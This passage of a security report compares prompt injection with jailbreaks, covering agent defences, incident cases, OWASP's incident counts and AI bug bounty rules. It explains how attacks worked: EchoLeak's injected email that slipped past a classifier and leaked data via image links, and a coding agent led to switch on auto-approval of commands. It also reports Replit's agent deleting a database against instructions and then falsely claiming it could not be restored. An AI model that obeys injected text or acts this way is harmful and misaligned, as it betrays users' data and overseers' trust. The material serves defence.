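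In Xu and colleagues' tests on eight models, no attacks succeeded with both restrictions in place. When they let the planner add actions after reading the data, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they removed the final check instead, 106 succeeded. Fixing the plan before reading the data also prevents CapLite from completing some tasks, because the plan can't repeat a step for every message CapLite finds or choose an action based on what a message contains.

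### Several agents, screens and long plans

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tried to extend CaMeL to a system in which a coordinating agent delegated work to two others, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the system to send a summary of some job applications over Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider as well. The first two agents treated this text as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the email.

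The researchers had switched off CaMeL's data policies, so a rule about recipients might have caught this attack. The attack still shows that a system can be vulnerable even when each of its agents is protected. The researchers propose passing instructions and data between agents separately. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and never with the new method. The new method reduced usefulness only modestly for the strongest models.

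Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because the privileged model has to plan every click without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had this model write plans with alternatives for whatever might appear. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches in AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

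An attacker can also exploit a fixed plan without adding an instruction. Many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. The fake notice steered the agent down a branch that was already in the plan, which the researchers call branch steering. A policy for a "send email" tool can check the recipient, but it is difficult to write a useful policy for "click here" because it could mean almost anything.

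Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a map of its possible paths and tests rules such as

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

Under this rule, no path through the program may send money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. If a path breaks the rule, the checker reports it and the privileged model tries to rewrite the program. This can avoid running a long plan that would fail at its last step. The checker sometimes rejects a safe program because it allows for more repetitions of a loop than would occur.

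### What these controls don't stop

The threatening letter in case A passes all of these controls. The request comes from the user, the letter contains no stolen data, and the user has named the recipient. If the application asks him to approve the letter, he will, because it is the one he wanted.

The controls also allow an abusive summary. If a web page contains an instruction to write racist insults, the quarantined model may put them in its answer, and the interpreter will show that answer to the user as planned.

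Separating the plan from the data also doesn't stop false answers, because a false answer breaks no rule about data. A model can still give a patient the wrong dose, however carefully the developer has separated the two.

The most awkward gap is that an injection can still mislead the user. Suppose a stranger's email makes the quarantined model write in its summary that a regular supplier has changed its bank account. The program still fetches the mail, summarises it and shows the user the result. The data-flow rules don't block this, because no data goes to anyone who lacks a right to it, and the user may then pay the stranger instead of the supplier.

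Xu and colleagues acknowledge that injected text can still change CapLite's final answer. They therefore excluded 20 of AgentDojo's 949 attack cases from each model's attack success rate, because the attacker in those cases only wanted a particular sentence in the reply. CapLite's score of zero means that no attack caused a forbidden action, but it does not measure whether the user could trust the reply.

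A developer can reduce this risk by having a separate model summarise each email and showing the sender's address beside each summary. The stranger could then distort the summary of his own email but not the summary of the supplier's. He could still lie in his email, as he could to someone without an assistant.

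## What do incident reports show about each kind of failure?

Incident reports show how products have failed in use, although many describe a flaw that a researcher found before any attacker did. The best-documented cases from 2024 to 2026 include thefts that didn't require any offensive text, as well as cases where a model produced offensive text but nothing was stolen. Counting such cases is much harder than describing them. When OWASP tried to count them for its 2026 list, prompt injection didn't make the top ten on incidents alone, even though it is the risk practitioners fear most.

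### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

The closest real counterpart to case B is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot answers questions using passages it retrieves from the user's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal this material by sending one email. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard public catalogue of software flaws.

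Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* traces an attack on Microsoft's Copilot through several defences. Microsoft had a classifier for injections in documents and emails, but Aim Labs' email got past it. Aim Labs had worded the email's instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the user's own files. The instructions then made Copilot put private data from those files into the address of an image.

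Copilot normally removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed a format in which the address is written separately from the rest of the link. The user's software then automatically loaded the image the link pointed to. Microsoft allowed images only from approved servers, one of the controls in the threat model for the email assistant. But one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and that service passed the data to the attacker's server.

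The attack crossed two trust boundaries, first from a stranger's email into the model's input and then from the model's output into the user's browser. Reporters called it "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click a link, although they did have to use Copilot. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and said it had all three parts of his "lethal trifecta".

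Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft made the repair itself, so customers didn't have to do anything. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that attackers could have stolen data through a major product, but not that they did.

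A harmful-content filter would have found nothing to flag, because the email could read like ordinary office correspondence and the answer contained an image link with some business data.

### A coding agent that could change its own settings

The second case, CVE-2025-53773, affected GitHub Copilot, a separate Microsoft product that helps programmers write code. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could use text in a source file or web page to take over Copilot's agent mode in the editor Visual Studio Code. The agent normally had to ask the programmer before running a command, but it could edit project files without asking. One of those files held the editor's settings, including an experimental option to approve every command automatically.

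The agent followed injected instructions to turn on that option and then run the attacker's command. The boundary between the model and its tools failed. Rehberger's demonstration only opened a calculator, but an attacker could have run malware the same way. He reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft released a fix in August 2025.

The agent could switch off approval requests, so the attacker didn't need a programmer who was tired of approving them. A harmful-content filter would probably have missed this too, since the crucial edit changed one legitimate setting from "false" to "true". A filter that looked for malicious commands might have caught the next step, depending on what the attacker chose to run. The dependable remedy is to put the settings where the agent can't change them without permission.

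### A breach in which the attackers were the users

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's round-up of selected incidents for the first quarter of 2026 includes a breach of Mexican government agencies. Unlike the two Copilot flaws, this was an actual attack with victims. As Claw Times describes it, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and related tools to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits from late December 2025 into January 2026. The operation exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data.

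But the attackers were Claude's users, and they asked it to help them break into other people's computers. They reached Claude through the chat itself, and the boundary they crossed was the one around the agencies' systems, so no one had attacked an LLM application. For Anthropic this was a failure of harmlessness, like the threatening letter in case A, and for the agencies it was a security failure.

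This is the only one of the three security cases that a harmful-content filter had a good chance of detecting. A request for an exploit against a government website usually breaks a content policy, although an attacker can present it as authorised testing. Anthropic could respond by banning accounts and improving its detection of misuse, while the agencies had to repair their own systems. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies could reduce Claude's permissions inside the attackers' own set-up.

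OWASP nevertheless classified the breach under Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure, according to Claw Times. Sensitive Information Disclosure describes the result well enough, since the agencies lost private data, but the data didn't leak from the AI application. Excessive Agency is harder to justify, because the tools did what the attackers wanted. A developer who read only the labels could mistake the breach for something like EchoLeak.

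### Grok's posts and Air Canada's refund

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised a few days later. It blamed a change to the software around the model, which had restored old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not be afraid to offend people. Polish officials said they would report Grok to the European Commission.

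Grok was allowed to post from its own account, and the posts revealed no private data. Limiting its permissions would have helped only by stopping it from posting at all. Companies sell hate-speech classifiers for this kind of failure, and one that checked each reply before publication would probably have caught the worst posts.

The case still partly resembles injection, because strangers' posts influenced what Grok wrote. According to xAI, the restored instructions made it echo extremist views in those posts. But Grok was following its developer's instructions when it did so, and no stranger had to override them. xAI's remedy was to remove the instructions.

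Air Canada's chatbot caused harm with polite text. In November 2022 it told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the argument that the airline wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said.

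The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot used a large language model, and the conversation took place before most companies had one. The case is therefore better evidence about who is liable for a false answer than about how often LLMs give false answers. Checking the answer against the airline's written policy might have helped Moffatt, but a hate-speech filter or a permission check would not have.

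### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to make changes without permission. It still deleted his production database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. No one had attacked the agent or injected any text.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. This false statement was a different kind of failure from deleting the database, which exceeded the agent's authority. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost data that he was able to save.

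Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases. This separation applies least privilege, but it doesn't stop an agent from giving false advice about backups. A harmful-content filter would not have flagged either the deletion command or the advice.

Replit's agent, like the coding agent in Siu and colleagues' example, doesn't fit neatly into either type, but the repair would have been the same under either label.

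### The 7,714 incidents behind OWASP's ranking

Six cases can show how failures happen, but not how common each kind is. For its 2026 list, OWASP assembled records of 7,714 incidents. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that they came from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database. The project built classifiers to sort the records and found that 6,639 had enough detail. The other 1,075, about 14%, did not count toward the ranking.

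Leaving those out would not have changed injection's share if injection had been as common among them as among the rest. But short reports may be more likely to describe what happened than how it happened. For example, "Chatbot reveals customer data" is enough to identify a disclosure but not the injection that may have caused it.

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten on raw incident counts, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data, which Respan describes as the widest disagreement on the list. Sensitive information disclosure ranked high in both the vote and the incident data.

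OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. If both are scores from 0 to 1, with v for the vote and d for the incident data, an entry's total is

0.75v + 0.25d

The incident data can then change the gap between two entries by at most 0.25. An entry that leads another by more than a third of a point in the vote will stay ahead regardless of the data, because the vote has a weight of 0.75 and 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25. Prompt injection could therefore stay first with almost no recorded incidents if its lead in the vote was large enough.

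A weighted average of the ranks would have given a different result. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, so its average rank would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If Sensitive Information Disclosure ranked second in both, its average would be 2, placing it above prompt injection. OWASP must have taken the size of the lead in the vote into account, or combined the vote and the data in some other way.

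OWASP's project leaders wanted to prevent one noisy year of data from overriding the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. That caution is sensible, but the three-quarters weight they gave to that judgement was still a choice. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, and would probably have risen further with equal weights. The ranking is best read as expert opinion, modestly corrected by the data.

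Injection could miss the top ten only if OWASP also sorted the incidents into at least eleven categories. Respan reports that OWASP considered some narrower risks and merged them into existing entries. Attacks hidden in images and audio, for example, went into Prompt Injection. If the raw count counted those attacks separately, it understated injection as the final list defines it.

### A flaw and a harmed customer both count as one

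Vulnerability databases such as the CVE list record flaws, whereas harm databases such as the AI Incident Database record events. The CVE list gives each flaw an agreed name, and the AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about AI causing harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that the CVE programme partly inspired the incident database, which is meant to make similar incidents less likely.

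In a simple count, EchoLeak and Air Canada's false answer each add one. EchoLeak is a flaw that could have exposed many organisations but has no known victims, while the false answer was a single event that had one victim and cost Air Canada about 812 dollars. If an attacker used one flaw against a thousand companies and all of them reported it, that might add one record to a database of flaws and a thousand to a database of events.

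The number of incidents from each kind of database therefore matters a great deal, but OWASP's announcement refers only to "thousands" of incidents, and Wilson's account gives a total with no breakdown. Invicti mentions only vulnerability databases, which makes the high ranking of misinformation look stranger than it is. A false answer that no attacker caused clearly belongs in a collection of AI harms, but it often involves no flaw that would qualify for a CVE number.

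An invented example shows how much the mixture could matter. Suppose misinformation makes up 30% of the harm records and 1% of the vulnerability records, and prompt injection makes up 1% and 8%. If h is the share of all records that come from the harm database, the two categories' shares of the total are

misinformation: 0.30h + 0.01(1 − h)

injection: 0.01h + 0.08(1 − h)

When a tenth of the records come from the harm database, injection leads misinformation by 7.3% to 3.9%. When half do, misinformation leads by 15.5% to 4.5%. The order changes when the harm database supplies about 19% of the records. OWASP could therefore reverse the order by adding more records of one kind, even if the products people use had not changed.

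The definition of an incident has a similar effect. The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* had 7,725 entries in mid-2026, only 11 more than OWASP's collection, though the similar size doesn't show that OWASP used it. The dataset includes real attacks, disclosed flaws, researchers' demonstrations and red-teaming findings. It also has an entry for each test in the scanner garak and for each attack plugin or strategy in promptfoo. If a developer adds ten injection tests to one of these tools, the dataset could gain ten incidents even if nobody attacked a product.

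The dataset marks how carefully each entry has been vetted and distinguishes real attacks from research, so a careful user can exclude the tests, but a simple row count includes them. Enkrypt AI, a security company, separates harm that a real party suffered from harm that a researcher showed to be possible in its *Agent Incident Registry*, and argues that once lists mix the two, "the counts mean nothing". That is too strong, because a demonstrated flaw is useful to anyone who has to fix it. But an estimate of how often attackers succeed shouldn't count both EchoLeak and the Mexican breach.

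The Misinformation figure may also be high because it includes deepfakes and scams, in which people use AI to deceive others on purpose. Harm databases contain many of these. If OWASP's classifiers filed them under Misinformation, the category includes cases where the AI worked as its user intended. Checking answers against a reliable source, the remedy for Air Canada's problem, would not prevent those cases.

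### Does good defence explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low count for injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further, concluding that low counts mean the defences are working.

Defence is only one of several things that determine the count. For attacks on deployed products, the expected number of records filed under injection is roughly

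N = A × s × r × f

where A is the number of attempted injections, s is the share that succeed, r is the share of successes that someone reports, and f is the share of those reports that a database files as injection. With 10,000 attempts, a success rate of 2%, a reporting rate of 10% and half the reports filed as injection, N is 10. Cutting any one of the four in half reduces it to 5. OWASP's explanation concerns s, but the count alone can't show which of the four is low.

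Some evidence supports a low s. The newest models resist injection much better than those of 2024, and good permissions can make a successful injection harmless. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that limiting an agent to one record instead of a whole database turns "a breach into a log entry". An injection contained this way wouldn't appear in a public incident database.

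In the same article, however, Wilson says that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The defence effect could still be real, because permissions may make up for what models miss, but Wilson's claim fits badly with Invicti's more reassuring version. Working hard to prevent a flaw also evidently doesn't guarantee a low count. Developers have fought SQL injection for decades and have a dependable fix, yet it still came third in MITRE's 2024 ranking of dangerous software weaknesses, which draws on recorded flaws.

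OWASP's explanation for the low count is also difficult to prove wrong. OWASP takes the low count to show that teams are holding off a dangerous attack, but a high count would also have shown that injection is dangerous. To test the explanation, OWASP would need to know how many injections were attempted and blocked, and vulnerability and harm databases don't generally record failed attacks.

**Under-reporting** would lower r. An injection can steal data without the user noticing, because the assistant may still give a sensible answer. A supplier can also fix a service on its own servers without customers installing anything, so it has less need to announce the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the EchoLeak entry, names the product but gives only a dash for the version number. Microsoft published this flaw anyway, but another company might not have.

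Reports of harm have gaps too. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies records from the AI Incident Database, reporting is voluntary and some sampling bias is inevitable. People are more likely to report what they can see. Millions of people could see Grok's posts, and Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer he received, but the victim of a theft that leaves no visible sign may have nothing to report.

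Classifying the cases by effect would lower f. The entries on OWASP's list overlap, and most of the six cases fit more than one. In this table, OWASP chose the entries for the Mexican breach from its 2025 list. The entries for the other cases are based on its 2026 definitions.

| Case | Entries that fit | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Improper Output Handling | None |
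| GitHub Copilot | Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency | None |
| Mexican agencies | Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure | About 150 gigabytes of data exposed |
| Grok | No clear place | Antisemitic posts in public |
| Air Canada | Misinformation | One customer misled |
| Replit | Excessive Agency, Misinformation | Data temporarily lost |

A classifier that had to choose one entry for EchoLeak could reasonably choose Sensitive Information Disclosure, which would leave the count for injection unchanged. Microsoft's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News, mentions both the method, "AI command injection", and the disclosure of information, but a press report about a similar theft might mention only the disclosure. Recording injection attacks as disclosures could also explain part of the high count for disclosure, though many disclosures happen without an injection, such as when staff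 paste confidential data into a chatbot.

Better software wouldn't remove this ambiguity, because even a tool that performs well can't determine how the attacker got in if the report leaves that out. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which also uses a language model to classify incidents, reports that its tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but it has the same limit.

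**Easier attacks** would lower A. SC Media reports that OWASP's round-up for the first quarter of 2026 traced many risks to misconfigurations, excessive permissions and design flaws, and found attackers exploiting weaknesses in identity systems and supply chains. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password has little reason to write a prompt injection. But the round-up covers only a selection of incidents, so it can't show what share of attackers choose each route.

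Filing by effect and the mixture of sources are the best-supported of these explanations, because both are visible in individual records. Good defence probably contributes too, but the published figures don't show how much. OWASP could learn more by labelling a few hundred records from Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency twice, once by how the attacker got in and once by what happened. If many turned out to be injections, the low count would be due more to filing than to defence. Ranking the vulnerability records and the harm records separately would show the effect of the mixture.

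Until then, the low count of injection incidents is a poor reason to spend less on defending against injection. Nor is the high count for misinformation a good reason to buy a content filter, since a filter would easily have let through the false answers in the Air Canada and Replit cases.

### Did confusion between the two attacks cause breaches?

Promptfoo's makers say that treating jailbreaks and injections alike led to breaches in 2025. If they are right, this would be the most direct evidence that treating them alike does damage.

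"Breaches" is too strong a word for the GitHub Copilot flaw, one of their two examples, because Rehberger demonstrated an attack and Microsoft fixed the flaw. He attributes the failure to the agent's ability to edit its own settings without approval. A team could make that mistake even if it fully understood the difference between an injection and a jailbreak.

Their other example, the coding tool Cursor, had a similar flaw that summer, CVE-2025-54135. Aim Labs showed that if the agent read a stranger's message through a connection to Slack, the message could make it add a command to a settings file. Cursor ran the command before the user had approved the edit. Here too, the researchers explained the flaw in terms of what the agent could write and when the software acted on it.

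EchoLeak counts against the claim more directly, because it shows that a company can distinguish the two attacks correctly and still fail to stop one of them. Microsoft had built a classifier specifically for injections from outside sources. The attack worked because that classifier missed the email and the controls on links and images had gaps.

OWASP's round-ups don't support the claim either. For the first quarter of 2026, SC Media reports technical and organisational causes, but not confusion over terms. For the second quarter, the OWASP GenAI Security Project draws its lessons from six selected cases, and advises defenders to restrict tools and credentials, track where inputs came from and monitor what agents do.

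None of these accounts identifies a team that suffered a breach because it relied on a jailbreak test or a harmful-content filter to stop an injection. But post-mortems usually explain how an attack worked, not why a company bought one product rather than another months earlier, so confusion could have influenced that decision without appearing in the report. Evidence would have to come from records of the decision, such as a risk assessment that accepted a low jailbreak rate as proof that an email assistant was safe from strangers. Without such records, the claim about 2025 remains a guess. A similar claim about EchoLeak, the best-documented injection of that year, would be wrong.

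## How do bug bounty and vulnerability programmes treat the two?

Companies that invite outsiders to report flaws must decide whether each report describes a security vulnerability or a harmful output, who should fix it and what to pay the finder. A standing offer to pay for such reports is called a bug bounty. Under their published rules, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay nothing for a report of a threatening letter like the one in case A. Most of them would pay for a report of a theft like the one in case B, at least in principle.

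### What each company pays for

Microsoft publishes a severity scale for flaws in AI systems. It rates a prompt injection Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, with no interaction from the victim. If the victim has to click something, the rating is Important. Microsoft lists categories of harmful content, such as hate speech and inciting violence, separately and does not rate their severity. It decides only whether a report of such content is in scope for investigation.

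Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000, but at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the class that includes prompt injection. It normally pays nothing for content issues or for injections that affect only the attacker. It also excludes system prompt extraction, which Microsoft doesn't consider a vulnerability. OWASP, however, gives hidden context its own entry.

Google launched a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But heise online's *Google* reports that an injection qualifies if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account. Google probably pays for an attack's effects, whatever the technique, which would explain the difference. These effects include leaking sensitive data and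 changing a victim's account, and injection can cause both. In one example, an attacker uses a calendar entry to make the assistant open someone's smart shutters. Google pays up to $20,000 for account changes in its most important products, including Gmail, and up to $15,000 for theft of sensitive data. Bonuses can raise a reward to $30,000.

OpenAI has had a security bounty since 2023, when the maximum reward was $20,000 (Fortune, 2023). In March 2026 it added a public safety bounty for risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The safety bounty covers injection by third parties if the attacker's text hijacks the victim's agent at least half the time. OpenAI therefore lists case B under safety, while Microsoft rates the same attack as a security vulnerability. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which many people would call a safety problem.

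The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's security bounty cover infrastructure and code. They exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and give an email address for reporting them. They don't mention prompt injection. Someone who found case B in an Anthropic product could argue that the software should have stopped the message, and Anthropic could answer that the fault lay in the model's response. The rules are clearer about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks for permission before running a command. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to bypass this step, but is working on a general fix and expects to close many of the reports as duplicates.

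Anthropic and OpenAI also run restricted bounties, included in the table, for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. The source for the $250 minimum in OpenAI's safety bounty is *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay that criticises the narrow scope of all these schemes.

| Programme | Jailbreaks and offensive output | Indirect injection | Reward |
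|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Copilot | Unpaid, but reportable as "AI derived harm" | Critical or Important if it steals data or takes privileged actions | $250 to $30,000, with up to $8,000 for inference manipulation |
| Google, AI products | Unpaid, with reporting inside each product | Paid if it has a listed effect, such as leaking data | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | Out of scope | In scope if it works at least half the time | From $250 |
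| Anthropic, security | Out of scope, with an email address for reports | Not mentioned | $100 for reports that only change documentation; no range in the rules |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Outside its purpose | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Outside its purpose | Up to $25,000 |

Being in scope doesn't guarantee payment. Willison (2025) reported that Google listed data theft through injection as a "known issue" in its coding tool Antigravity, which made such reports ineligible for a reward. Microsoft similarly excludes patterns of flaws for which it is already investigating broad fixes. A more specific finding can still earn a bounty. Pillar Security reported an injection that ran an attacker's code in Antigravity despite its Secure Mode, and Google patched the flaw and paid a bounty, according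 to CyberScoop.

### Why most harmful outputs earn nothing

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains why Google excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty programme. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact on anyone else is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, which no company could remove one by one.

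The last reason is probably the strongest. When an attacker steals data through an image address, the company can block the address, and the reporter can check that the attack no longer works. No equivalent change stops a model from writing threats. Developers can train it further or adjust a filter, but a differently worded prompt may still succeed. OpenAI gives much the same reason when it calls disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", as quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

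Security teams can close a prompt injection report by repairing the software around the model, but the model can still follow instructions from untrusted sources.

Reproducibility is another obstacle. Brown and Jaycox write that a clear report with a video sometimes isn't enough, because closely related models respond differently and even the same model may give different answers to the same input. Staff who fail to reproduce an attack can't tell whether the report is wrong or the attack works once in a hundred attempts. If it works with probability p each time, the number of independent attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

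k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.5, k is about 4.3, so five attempts are enough. For p = 0.01, staff need 299 attempts. OpenAI's 50% rule therefore saves a lot of work, but it excludes unreliable attacks that could do serious damage in a mass mailing. OpenAI's fuller rules allow for less reliable attacks with a high impact, but the finder has to show that the result wasn't due to chance.

Injections and harmful outputs both depend on what a model happens to write, so this difficulty affects them equally and can't justify treating them differently. It does make a visible effect more useful as evidence, because staff can confirm that an invoice reached an outside address but have to judge whether a letter is threatening enough to break a policy.

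The companies also need to get each report to people who can act on it. A team that repairs access controls usually can't retrain a model. SecurityWeek quotes Google's view that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asks users to report these issues inside the product, with details of the model and the context. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, depending on scope and ownership.

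### When a jailbreak is worth $35,000

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was starting to test one, with rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now pays up to $35,000, more than Microsoft or Google normally offers for a prompt injection.

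Anthropic avoids most of Google's difficulties by defining the target narrowly. A jailbreak must be new and universal (it works across many requests), and it must draw detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful questions about biology. Anthropic gives accepted participants the questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as its latest product, and pays them according to a grading rubric. The fixed questions make results comparable, and the universality requirement stops participants from claiming a reward for every small rewording. Participants also attack a particular guardrail, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so developers know which component to improve.

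In its 2025 biology bounty, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get them answered with several prompts. A later version used five questions.

These programmes treat a defeated guardrail as a failure worth studying in itself, much as Qi and colleagues recommend. They also show that Google's objections apply less to jailbreaks themselves than to an open invitation to report any jailbreak. A company that cares enough about one type of harm can write a test for harmful outputs of that type, but none of the four has done so for threatening letters.

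### Cases A and B at Microsoft

Suppose the email assistant is Microsoft 365 Copilot in Outlook. Microsoft ran a bounty for this product from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event.

A participant who wants to report case B sends the stranger's email to a test account and asks Copilot to go through the new mail. When Copilot forwards the invoice, she types a command to get the conversation's identifier. She gives the reply a thumbs-down and enters "MSRC report" and the identifier in the feedback box. She then files a report through the Microsoft security response centre's portal, selects Copilot as the product, and describes the attack and what Copilot should have done.

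Microsoft's staff check that the attack works on the latest version and harms someone other than the attacker. The severity depends on whether the victim's request that Copilot go through his mail counts as interaction. EchoLeak, which reporters called zero-click, needed a similar request, so a Critical rating seems likely. If Copilot had shown the message and waited for a click, the rating would be Important. A Critical information disclosure flaw would earn $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the quality of the report, and an Important one $1,250 to $4,000. Microsoft then has a flaw to repair and may publish a CVE entry. A report filed in April would have come too late for this bounty, even though the flaw was just as severe.

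For case A, the reporter uses the same portal but selects "AI derived harm" as the impact. The letter fits Microsoft's category for inciting violence, which includes threats. Staff consider the depth of the reply, how available the information is and the nature of the interaction, then decide whether to investigate. They don't rate the report's severity, and Microsoft pays no bounty, whether or not the user needed a jailbreak. Microsoft says such reports inform its standards and product decisions, so the report may still have an effect, but the reporter can't expect a specific fix.

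A summary that misleads the user into paying a stranger instead of a supplier fits neither route well. The attacker has manipulated the output without stealing data or using the assistant's privileges, so the attack doesn't meet Microsoft's definition of Critical or Important, even though the victim could lose far more than in case B. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* came closer to covering this attack, because they accepted injections into tools whose responses guide decisions that directly affect victims.

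### CVE numbers and severity scores

A flaw can get a CVE number only if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The product's supplier often assigns the number, so Case B can receive one if the supplier accepts that its product was at fault. Case A doesn't qualify, because the model did what its user asked and nobody lost control of anything.

A CVE entry for an AI product may have little to do with what a model writes. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a data leak, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that Microsoft attributes to improper checking of input. Another CIRCL record gives a flaw in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service the maximum score of 10. The flaw was server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf and was a problem in web applications long before language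 models.

These scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the calculation starts with the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A):

impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

CVSS counts each loss as 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. In case A all three are zero, so the impact is zero, and CVSS then sets the whole score to zero. Instructions for making a nerve agent would get the same score. CVSS measures damage to systems and their data, so a score of zero doesn't mean the instructions are harmless.

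For case B, a scorer might rate the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity as low, giving an impact of about 0.66. The scorer then considers how hard the attack is. If the attack works over the internet, needs no account or action by the victim, and causes damage beyond the vulnerable component, the score is 9.3, the same as EchoLeak's. If the scorer counts the victim's request to go through his mail as an action, the score falls to 8.2 and the rating drops from Critical to High.

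CVSS is also better suited to attacks that are more reliable than many injections. It rates an attack's complexity as low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and as high otherwise. An injection that works 3% of the time hardly meets that condition. Rating the complexity of case B as high would lower its score from 9.3 to 7.5, and CVSS has no complexity rating between low and high.

The bug bounty platform Intigriti separates the two in a similar way. If an injection makes a customer-service chatbot return another customer's order, CVSS works because the chatbot has breached confidentiality. Intigriti says harmful or biased output doesn't fit CVSS, because the damage is to people, a brand or a company's standing with regulators. A company that ranked all its reports by CVSS would therefore put every harmful output last, so it needs another measure for them.

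### A common way to report flaws

Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue for much broader programmes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They want developers of general-purpose AI to accept reports of many kinds of flaws on a standard form, and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. They also want shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

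Scope rules make finders choose a programme before anyone has investigated, when they may not know whether an agent's strange behaviour comes from its permissions, the model or a stranger's text. The standard form would help by letting the company make that choice after it receives the report. The company could still score the threatening letter and the stolen invoice on separate scales and give them to different teams.

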